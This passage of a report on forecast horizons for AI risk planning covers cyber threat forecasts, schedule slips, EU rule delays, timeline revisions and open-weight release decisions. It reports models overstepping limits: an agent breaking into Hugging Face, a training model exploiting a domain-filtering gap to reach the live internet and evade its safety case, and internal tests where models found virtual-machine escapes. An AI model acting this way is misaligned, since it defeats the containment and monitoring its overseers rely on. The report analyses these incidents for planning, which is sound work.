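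If the developer reports the risks of internal use every three months, the authority could hear about the ability in October and finish in May 2028, leaving hospitals exposed for three months. The authority would do better if the developer had to report such an ability as soon as it found one. The authority could also save the month of deliberation by agreeing in advance what finding would start the work and who would pay.

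This buffer is too short to pass a new law and bring it into force. Even in Illinois, which had two laws to copy, seven months passed between the Senate's vote and the start of the main duties, not counting the time spent drafting. When the ability appears, an authority must therefore already have any powers it needs during the buffer, such as the power to order software fixes or demand information from developers.

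A laboratory could start checking orders for dangerous DNA sequences within months, but replacing old control systems in a power grid takes years. The government has to begin such slow work based on a forecast, because it would be too late if it waited for the ability to appear at the frontier. Developers can also lengthen the buffer by restricting access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Such restrictions may be worthwhile even if they only delay the spread, because a three-month delay would have protected the hospitals in the example.

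The buffer also helps attackers if the announcement reveals what is now possible. A developer can reduce that risk by telling the authority privately, as California and New York already allow for assessments of internal use. The bigger problem for defenders is probably getting fixes installed. A small hospital may not install a fix even when it has one, so a regulator should count the lead time until most users are protected, which can be long after the fix is published.

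### The UK's cyber threat assessment to 2027

In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published its forecast *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Its previous assessment, from January 2024, looked two years ahead, so the new one came out shortly before the old one expired. About two years is long enough for an organization to budget for new defences and install many of them. According to Armstrong, it is also about as far ahead as businesses usually extrapolate for operational planning.

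Even a stated end date can be ambiguous. "To 2027" could mean until the start of that year (20 months after publication) or until its end (32 months after). The difference could decide whether a two-year security project finishes in time.

The centre's analysts used standard terms for probability. On the scale UK intelligence analysts share, "almost certain" means at least 95%, "realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%, and "unlikely" means 25% to 35%.

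| Judgment | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|
| AI makes parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient, so attacks become more frequent and intense | almost certain |
| A divide opens between organizations that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a larger number that don't | almost certain |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | realistic possibility |
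| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks occur before 2027 | unlikely |

The first two judgments were fairly safe and are hard to score, because the assessment gave no threshold for the increase in attacks or the width of the divide. The third depends on what defenders do, so it can't be scored only by whether critical systems became more vulnerable.

The last judgment is the most useful to a planner because it has a date and could turn out wrong. The centre expected that advanced attacks would still need skilled people. Within six months, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organizations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. People still made a handful of decisions in each campaign, which fits the centre's judgment, but only narrowly.

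Then, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which shows that an AI agent could break into a real company's systems on its own before 2027. The centre's judgment looks wrong if it was forecasting what the technology could do, but not necessarily if it was forecasting what hostile groups would do, because no hostile group was behind the breach. The agent came from a leading developer and was taking part in a test that prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation.

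Either way, the forecast wasn't careless, since events given a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. A 30% forecast of something that happens has a squared error of 0.49, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters' forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad. It would be a mistake to ignore a threat just because it was forecast as unlikely. A hospital deciding in May 2025 whether to prepare for automated attacks faced roughly a one-in-three chance of needing the protection within 20 months, which was reason enough to start work on anything that would take that long.

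The assessment is now near the end of the period it covers. If the developer in the running example relied on it in January 2027, the assessment would be 20 months old, and it would be 29 months old by the October release. Its judgment about automated attacks would have expired before training began.

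## Revising the forecast when schedules slip

A forecast can also go out of date because the plan behind it has changed. Developers release models late, safeguards take longer to build than engineers promised, and legislatures postpone rules. The threat can also come earlier or later than predicted. These changes affect different parts of the calculation, so a planner who hears that "the schedule has slipped by six months" first has to find out which schedule slipped.

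| What slips | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The model's release | when public use starts, and usually when it ends | when attackers' tools reach a given level |
| A safeguard | how long the system goes without it | when the model and the threat arrive |
| A rule | when the law requires a safeguard | when people need the safeguard |
| The threat, in either direction | when each safeguard has to be ready | the release date, unless the developer moves it |

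Take one attack and one safeguard against it. Let $m$ be the month when attackers can first get at the model, $a$ the month when the attack becomes practical, and $s$ the month when the safeguard starts working. The system is exposed for

$$E = \max\big(0,\; s - \max(m, a)\big)$$

months. Exposure starts at the later of $m$ and $a$ because an attacker needs both access to the model and a method that works. A late rule affects the result through $s$, since some companies build a safeguard only when the law makes them.

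### A release that slips by six months

In the running example, suppose training ends in July 2027 as planned but the developer postpones the release from October 2027 to April 2028, 15 months after the decision to train. The developer then has to choose between keeping the two-year service life and keeping the old end date.

| | Original plan | Same service life | Same end date |
|---|---|---|---|
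| Release | October 2027 (month 9) | April 2028 (month 15) | April 2028 (month 15) |
| End of service | October 2029 (month 33) | April 2030 (month 39) | October 2029 (month 33) |
| Months on sale | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| Last attacks prepared with the service | July 2030 (month 42) | January 2031 (month 48) | July 2030 (month 42) |
| Deletion of the weights | October 2031 (month 57) | April 2032 (month 63) | October 2031 (month 57) |

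The fourth row adds nine months of preparation, as in the original coverage calculation. Either choice can be sensible. But if the sales team promises customers two years while the security team keeps its old forecast, that forecast won't cover the last six months of service.

A common mistake is to change the release date in the assessment without updating the threat estimate. If attackers' capabilities double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold during the six-month delay. In the accelerating scenario used earlier, the dangerous attack becomes practical in January 2028. The developer could have planned to strengthen its filters after the original October 2027 release, but with the release moved to April 2028, the stronger filters have to be ready at launch.

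The delay gives the developer more time to build filters. If they take four months to decide on and build, work can now start as late as December 2027 instead of September. The deadline for protecting the weights doesn't change, because training still ends in July 2027. Staff also use the model for nine months before release instead of three. If training had slipped instead of the release, first internal use would have moved too, and the developer would have had more time for both kinds of safeguard.

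The opposite mistake is to release the model on time when its safeguard is late. If the model is released in month 9 as originally planned, the attack becomes practical in month 12, and the stronger filters aren't ready until month 15, the model is exposed for three months. Postponing the release to month 15 would remove this exposure, but postponing it only to month 12 would not shorten it. The developer could also release in month 9 and switch off the riskiest features from month 12 to month 15, provided it notices in time that the attack has become practical.

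Companies can easily make this mistake because customers and investors know the launch date, whereas perhaps a dozen employees know when the filters are due. A developer can guard against it by requiring the safeguard to pass its tests before anyone can approve the launch.

### When to write a new forecast

Each assessment should expire at a named event or on a set date. The developer in the example might write in January 2027 that its assessment is valid until first internal use or 31 July 2027, whichever comes first. The developer would then need a new assessment at first internal use if training finished early, and on 31 July if training ran late. Without the expiry date, a delayed project could keep its old assessment for as long as the delay lasted.

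The developer should also decide in advance how long a delay it will tolerate before it writes a new forecast. If threats double every $d$ months and the developer can accept an error by a factor of $k$, the longest tolerable delay is

$$\Delta = d\,\log_2 k$$

With $k = 1.5$, the limit is 2.3 months (about ten weeks) if the doubling time is four months, and 3.5 months if it is six. The six-month delay in the example is well over both limits.

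Delays have to be added up from the date in the assessment. Otherwise a project that slips by a month six times in a row never reaches the limit.

When the limit is reached, the developer puts the new release date into the coverage calculation and recalculates when each safeguard has to be ready. It should test attackers' current tools again instead of multiplying the old estimate by 2.8, because the doubling time may have changed. It should also keep the old forecast and note why the date moved. If chips arrived late, the threat estimate still roughly holds, but if the model broke out of its test environment, the old estimate was wrong, however short the delay.

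### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's two pauses were short, and both came from discoveries of that second kind. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development.

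OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, as did many smaller jobs that didn't yet meet the new security standard. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research. The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false.

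*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the improvements weren't enough. On 20 September a model in training was supposed to identify a person by searching a stored copy of the web. The search tool returned nothing useful, so the model exploited a gap in domain-name filtering to reach a public chatbot on the live internet. In its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't do this and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the company stopped that run for good. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and had itself attacked the system again.

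Training resumed on 1 October. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the tests during the pause, in which teams of its own models looked for ways out. The models found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors, but they found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape virtual machines. OpenAI had kept connections open to a few services for logging and similar purposes. Its agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

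The September pause lasted no more than 11 days, so a developer that renewed its forecast only after a ten-week delay would have carried on with a safety case it knew to be false. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, proposed requiring safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back.

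In both cases the safeguard was late and OpenAI rightly delayed the model to match, but it acted only after a model had already got out. OpenAI hadn't published the original release dates, so outsiders can't tell how far they slipped. The UK's AI Security Institute saw a wider problem, and warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge during development.

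### Anthropic's record against its own dates

Anthropic publishes deadlines for its safety projects in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which its Responsible Scaling Policy has required since February 2026. The policy describes them as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old versions of these goals, so outsiders can compare each project with its first deadline.

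| Goal | First deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on retaining customers' data | 1 April 2026 | finished 29 March |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | done by 2 April |
| Plan for an isolated research environment | 15 May 2026 | new deadline of 30 September; "broadly achieved" |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | done by 8 July |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | done by the deadline |
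| Checks that training follows Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | partly done; goal dropped on 19 October |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | finished 6 October 2026 |

This is a fairly good record, but some of the goals were easy to meet on time, such as writing a report or choosing a project, and Anthropic graded them all itself. The jailbreak search was a harder goal. The automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight test questions and three generations of filters. It took one or two days, while the human contest had taken weeks to months.

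The isolated environment matters most for threat planning because it takes so long to build. In April, Anthropic gave itself six weeks to list the environment's components and estimate the costs and timing. In May it moved the deadline back by four and a half months because it wanted the same people to work on hardening its existing systems. Anthropic (2026) says it will strive to avoid weakening goals merely because it can't carry them out. This change may well be consistent with that, but the plan still arrived months later than expected. The company also revised its view of what was feasible. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

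Mowshowitz objects that the goals aren't commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by the new policy's lead author, defends the change on the grounds that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. Both views have some merit. A company that can never move a deadline will sometimes finish the wrong project just to meet it. But the Roadmap doesn't require Anthropic to delay a model when one of these deadlines slips, so a safeguard can fall behind the model it is meant to protect.

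The threat is already ahead of the Roadmap, so two of Anthropic's safeguards will be late even if it meets its own deadlines. As of October, Anthropic thought it plausible that AI could dramatically accelerate research "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have met most of its goals by then. On 10 November it announced that it had reached its threshold for automated research. Central monitoring of all its AI development, one of the measures it had planned for that point, is due on 1 January 2027, seven weeks after the announcement. Its broad security hardening is due on 1 July, almost eight months after the announcement.

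### Why plans run late

People usually finish projects later than they expect, a tendency Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described as the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). People predict how long a project will take by imagining its steps, and they neglect similar projects, even when they know that most of those ran late. Kahneman later told of a team writing a school textbook that expected to finish in about two years. One member, asked about comparable teams, recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team kept its original plan and finished eight years later.

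In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything would go badly, they predicted an average of 49 days.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned Kahneman and Tversky's proposed remedy into a working method called reference class forecasting. The planner collects similar finished projects, compares each one's planned and actual duration, and applies the resulting spread to the new plan. Suppose the developer in the running example looks up its last ten security projects and finds that half took no more than 1.35 times as long as planned and eight took no more than 1.8 times. The isolated data centre, planned at 18 months, then has an even chance of being ready within 24 months and an 80%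 chance within 32. Making the decision takes another three months, so to be 80% confident of having the data centre by July 2027, the developer would have had to start the decision process in August 2024, not October 2025.

Some evidence suggests that this helps. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested the method on 56 real projects, most of them in construction, and found that it predicted both cost and duration more accurately than two standard techniques. Buehler and colleagues found that recalling past assignments hardly improved students' predictions. The bias disappeared only when the students had to connect those memories to the current task. A lessons-learned document is therefore unlikely to do much unless people use it for the next estimate.

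The method is limited here because too few data centres have been built to RAND's highest security level to form a reference class, and because AI now speeds up some of the work, as it did for Anthropic's jailbreak search. Flyvbjerg also blames many overruns on promoters who deliberately understate costs and durations to win approval, and better statistics won't stop them unless someone else checks the estimate. Still, a forecast based on ten imperfectly similar projects is usually more accurate than a project manager's optimistic estimate.

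### The EU's postponed rules

Regulatory deadlines slip too. The EU's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, which are mostly narrower products than the general-purpose models discussed so far. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported, six days before the first duties had been due to apply.

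| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Supporters of the delay pointed out that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and that several member states hadn't yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules. Companies would have had to guess what the standards would require and perhaps do the work twice. Digital rights groups replied that the delay would leave people without protection and reward companies that hadn't prepared. Both sides have a point, but the late standards are the stronger argument for some delay, because a company can't show that it meets an unfinished standard, although they don't by themselves justify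 16 months.

The Commission had first proposed that the duties begin six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with the two new dates as the latest possible start. Lawmakers kept only the dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, since six months' notice is too short for any safeguard that takes longer to build. But if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027.

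With the duties postponed, a delay to a model can also change whether they apply to a product built on it. Suppose a software company builds a recruitment tool on the example's model and starts selling it in October 2027, two months before the duties begin. The tool could stay exempt for its whole life, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their makers later change the design significantly. If the model is six months late and the tool goes on sale in April 2028, the duties apply from the first day.

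### AI 2027 and its changing dates

Forecasters of the threat itself have had to move their dates in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, depicted AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 21 months after publication would take about 32 months (21 / 0.65), and the 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

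The press had already treated the scenario as a failed prediction. In January the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project said such coverage contained substantial errors, and cited a Guardian article with nearly the same headline as an example. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, pointed out that the group had already expected dates later than 2027 when it published the scenario. So part of the reported delay came from comparing the date in the scenario with a median forecast.

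AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then gave earlier dates for when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's revised measurements and now assumed that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also lowered the length of task he thought such AI would need to handle, from three years of human work to one.

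The next quarterly update also slipped, to mid-August, because other publications took priority. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the original scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. That milestone is harder than automated coding, so their views have changed more than the dates suggest.

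A planner should take the November dates seriously but not treat them as settled. They depend heavily on METR's uncertain estimate for a single company, and Lifland and colleagues hadn't yet worked out why their model was wrong.

### Whether a late threat discredits the forecast

If a threat hasn't arrived by its median forecast date, that isn't evidence of a bad forecast, because it should happen half the time. But if the forecaster postpones the date after every miss, the forecast can never be proved wrong. The developer needs a way to tell when a forecast is only running late and when to abandon it.

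Take the estimate from the EU form, with a 10% chance of arrival by month 4, 50% by month 11 and 90% by month 30, and apply it to an attack. Suppose the developer is 80% confident in the forecast and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is simply mistaken and the attack won't come for many years. If the forecast gave a probability $S$ that nothing would have happened by now, and nothing has, confidence falls from $c$ to

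$$c' = \frac{cS}{cS + (1-c)}$$

| Months without the attack | Confidence in the forecast | Chance of the attack in the next 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 18% |
| 11 | 67% | 28% |
| 30 | 29% | 10% |

If no attack has occurred by month 11, the developer should trust the forecast less but worry more about the next six months, because the forecast makes an attack most likely in this period. Cancelling the safeguard then would be a serious mistake. If there has still been no attack by month 30, that is substantial evidence against the forecast, and the developer could reasonably spend the money elsewhere.

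When a forecast threat is late, whether the predicted steps toward it have happened is better evidence than the delay alone. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule and that the quantitative ones were progressing at 65% of the predicted pace, so it was reasonable to conclude that the dates were too early. If the length of tasks AI systems could complete had stopped growing, moving the dates back would have been an excuse for keeping a failed forecast. The developer should write down in advance which result would make it abandon the forecast, and keep scoring the original dates even after it revises them.

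A developer should also be slower to cancel long projects than to revise forecast dates. Suppose a developer was about to order an isolated data centre in January 2026, dropped the idea after reading that the forecast for superintelligence had moved to 2034, and then ordered it after all in November 2026. If deciding and building take 21 months, the centre would be ready in August 2028 instead of October 2027. Continuing the design work in the meantime would have avoided some of that ten-month delay.

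## How the chosen horizon changes release, security and policy decisions

How far ahead a developer has to look before making a decision depends mainly on whether it can reverse that decision. A developer that cancels a data centre can order it again after losing some months, but it can't take back weights once it has published them.

### Three decisions at three horizons

In October 2027 the developer in the running example can either sell access to its model or publish the weights. Suppose either choice would bring everyone who benefits a combined $150 million in the first six months and a total of $500 million over two years, after which newer models replace this one. With either choice, someone may also work out how to use the model for an attack that does $3 billion of harm. If nobody intervenes, the developer estimates the chance of this, for both choices, at 1% within six months, 10%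 within three years and 25% within ten.

If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can change its filters, block users or shut the service down. In this example, these measures prevent nine in ten attacks. Service ends after two years and the last attackers need about nine months to prepare, so the danger stops growing within three years. If the developer has published the weights, it can't prevent any of the attacks.

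The third decision comes earlier, in January 2027, when the developer considers the isolated data centre. The centre costs an extra $200 million and opens in October 2028. It would prevent a theft that does $4 billion of harm, and the developer puts the chance of such a theft at 3% a year until it deletes the weights in October 2031. The table gives the expected net benefit of each choice in millions of dollars, counting from the date of the decision.

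| Decision | Six months | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted release | +147 | +470 | +470 |
| Open-weight release | +120 | +200 | −250 |
| Isolated data centre | −200 | −50 | +160 |

Over six months, publishing the weights looks better than not releasing the model, and paying to protect the weights looks like a waste of money. Over ten years, both conclusions reverse. The hosted release is better than publishing at every horizon. It would be worthwhile even if the developer's safeguards prevented nothing, because the danger ends soon after the service does.

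If the chance of an attack rises evenly between the third year and the tenth, publishing stops being worthwhile about six years after release. The data centre becomes worthwhile in June 2030, when it would have protected the weights for 20 months and prevented an expected $200 million of harm. The developer can't wait until June 2030 to decide, because a centre ordered then would open in March 2032, five months after the weights are gone.

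A high discount rate has much the same effect as a short horizon. If the developer discounts future benefits and harms at 10% a year, the ten-year loss from publishing shrinks from $250 million to about $50 million.

The decision to publish the weights depends most on the ten-year forecast. Publishing breaks even over ten years if the chance of an attack is about 17% instead of 25%, and no forecaster can tell those two apart that far ahead. The developer can avoid relying on this forecast by starting with a hosted release, watching how people use the model, and deciding about the weights later. It can't publish the weights first and then restrict people to the hosted version.

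A company can quickly withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but a government order could not have the same effect on published weights. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export control order, received at 5:21 pm on 12 June, that barred foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer. It restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). Customers who had done nothing wrong temporarily lost a product they were paying for.

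Withdrawing a hosted model has limits, though, because an attacker who has already used it to write a working exploit still has the exploit.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for selective openness, a middle course between closed and fully open models, partly so that today's choices don't rule out safe openness later, when models are more capable and harder to govern. Delaying publication is the simplest way to keep options open. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the running example, a two-week delay would cost about $12 million in lost benefits, and would pay for itself if the extra testing reduced the chance of an attack by 0.4 percentage points. But testing only achieves that if the company is willing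 to withhold the weights after a bad result, since users can often remove any safeguards it adds.

### The problem of small steps

Many developers would dispute the open-weight row in the table. They would count only the marginal risk of their own release, which is nearly always small over a short horizon.

Suppose that publishing a new ability to attack software creates a 3% chance each year of a major incident. The first developer to publish it expects a rival to do the same within four months, so it counts only four months of risk, or 1%. The rival and all later developers count no added risk, because the ability is already public. Without better defences, the chance of at least one incident over ten years is $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%, but the developers have together counted only one percentage point of it.

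Some safety frameworks contain a version of this reasoning. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI companies define dangerous hacking ability. Amazon's threshold counted only the help a model gives a moderately skilled attacker beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. Each public release improves those tools, which raises the level the next model has to exceed.

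Suppose each new model is 20% more capable than the best public one, and companies withhold a model only if it is at least 25% more capable. With one release a quarter, companies would release every model, and after three years public models would be $1.2^{12}$, or about nine times, as capable as at the start. If companies also compared each model with the starting point and held a full review once capability had doubled, the fourth release would trigger a review.

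Marginal risk is still a sensible measure for a small developer that can't influence its rivals, because refusing to publish would lose it users and prevent almost no harm. It makes much less sense for a leading developer, because rivals learn from its models and can cite its releases to justify their own. A government has to deal with the whole 26%, whoever caused it, so it needs to assess all the releases together, over a longer period than any one company does.

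Small increases in capability are dangerous mainly when nobody tracks the total, and they also have an advantage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, assumes that general capabilities won't jump far as long as computing and research effort grow gradually. If so, developers can test their safeguards on each model and find mistaken assumptions before the next one. If they instead released nothing for three years and then released a model nine times as capable, defenders would have had no practice with the models in between.

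### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview was a large step, at least in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. Epoch AI was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws.

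Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not make the model generally available. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to 11 partner organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

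How much they could fix depended on how soon other companies would release models with similar powers. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, told Axios (2026) that this would happen in six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. If it had been only one month away, the restriction would have achieved little.

At least one rival was close behind. Axios reported in the same newsletter that OpenAI was finalizing a similar model for a small group of companies. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, while Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. Only Mythos Preview completed a second simulation. Epoch AI found that some comparisons used by sceptics to argue that the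 two models were equal had tested an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Compared with the earlier estimate of six to 18 months, the latest date is four months sooner and the earliest is two months later. The change in the earliest date is easy to miss because both ranges start at six months, but they are counted from different dates. The estimates also cover slightly different events, since it takes longer for many companies to catch up than for the first few.

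By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, and fixing them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that the company had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often the work of volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

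Anthropic expected the scans it had already done to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 in the six and a half weeks since the April announcement, and at that rate patching them all would take more than six years. The rate was bound to rise, because most of the reports were recent and the usual deadline for fixing a flaw is 90 days. But even at ten times the rate, the work would take almost eight months. Companies that could fix their own code fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

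It is hard to say how much of this required Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that 21 large organizations reported 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average, but noted that a surge in spending could explain part of the increase. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If older models could have found many of the flaws, defenders could have started looking for them months earlier, without waiting for a dangerous model.

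The restriction lasted nine weeks. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it didn't have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, quoted an Anthropic executive who said the company had grown more confident in its safeguards. In risky areas such as biology and cybersecurity, these block Fable's answer and usually pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic hasn't explained what changed between those dates. The safeguards may have been almost finished, but Anthropic had also just filed confidentially to go public, so outsiders can reasonably wonder whether commercial pressure played a part.

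The first open-weight model at about this level seems to have arrived slightly before the earliest date in Graham's estimate. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, judges in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold. Its weights came out around the end of August, just under five months after Anthropic's announcement. Lambert's assessment is one person's judgment, and AISI's tests had found the previous version, GLM-5.2, comparable to closed models four to seven months older, none of them as strong as Mythos Preview.

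Early in October, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible harm. Within weeks, a rush of critical flaws in widely used software were disclosed, which some people called Black October. Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. A month is a very short horizon for judging a permanent release, particularly when attackers may take most of a year to prepare. But successful defenders would also produce a rush of newly disclosed flaws, so October doesn't prove that restricting Mythos was necessary.

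On balance, the restriction looks like a reasonable decision based on a mediocre forecast. Giving defenders a head start made sense whether rivals were six or 18 months away, and Anthropic could lift the restriction at any time. The forecast mattered more for deciding how large the effort should be. Six months was clearly too short for volunteers to fix thousands of flaws, so Anthropic could have planned for help with patching from the start.

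### Acting when nobody knows the date

Bengio and colleagues' evidence dilemma, between acting too early and acting too late, applies well beyond this case, but it is incomplete as advice because both sides of almost any argument about AI can appeal to it. The three decisions suggest that a government can act on thin evidence if the measure is easy to repeal, or if it takes so long to build that waiting would rule it out. It should have better evidence before adopting a measure that is both burdensome and hard to undo, such as a permanent ban on a kind of research.

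Because the dates are uncertain, Google DeepMind prefers safeguards that it can put in place at any time. Shah and colleagues are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive but think it could plausibly arrive by 2030. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit easily into how developers already train models, and accept that some slower research might have given stronger guarantees. This works well for the example's request filter, which takes four months to decide on and build.

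This approach works badly for the isolated data centre, which takes 21 months to build. A developer that invests only in measures it can complete quickly will never be ready for a threat that requires a slow one. The approach also still needs forecasts. Shah and colleagues themselves suggest preparing protections against misuse according to forecasts of when a model will reach a dangerous threshold. They also plan only for the next several increases in scale, however long those take. If AI speeds up research, several increases could happen in less time than it takes to build a data centre.

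Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the most speculative forecasts should guide policy. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argued that neither similar past events nor any accepted theory can supply a probability that AI will destroy humanity, so the published figures are only personal judgments. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues for resilience, meaning measures that limit damage and help society recover whatever AI turns out to do. They prefer this to restricting powerful AI to a few companies, which they think would create single points of failure.

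In December 2026, after two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated network in every run they completed, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reduce what they expose to the internet, patch flaws within hours and keep tested backups (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The test had no security staff fighting back, and the centre cautioned that it didn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But the advice is good even if the test exaggerated the danger, because human hackers exploit the same weaknesses.

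Project Glasswing also showed that resilience takes time to build, which is the main difficulty with relying on it. Maintainers who had patched 75 of 530 flaws were not yet resilient, and a health authority that can afford to replace only some of its old equipment needs a forecast to choose which. The centre itself forecast that open models would have hacking skills comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. Resilience is also little use against a harm so severe that society can't recover, which is why Shah and colleagues want to prepare before there is clear evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is strongest for measures worth taking under every plausible forecast, and it gives much less guidance about whether to publish a model's weights.

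Others would spread effort across short and long timelines. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014) that work such as training researchers and choosing a direction is worth more if done early, while work on the details of a particular risk is often better done later, when the risk is better understood. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), added a reason to prioritise risks that might come early: if they come late, more people will have had time to work on them.

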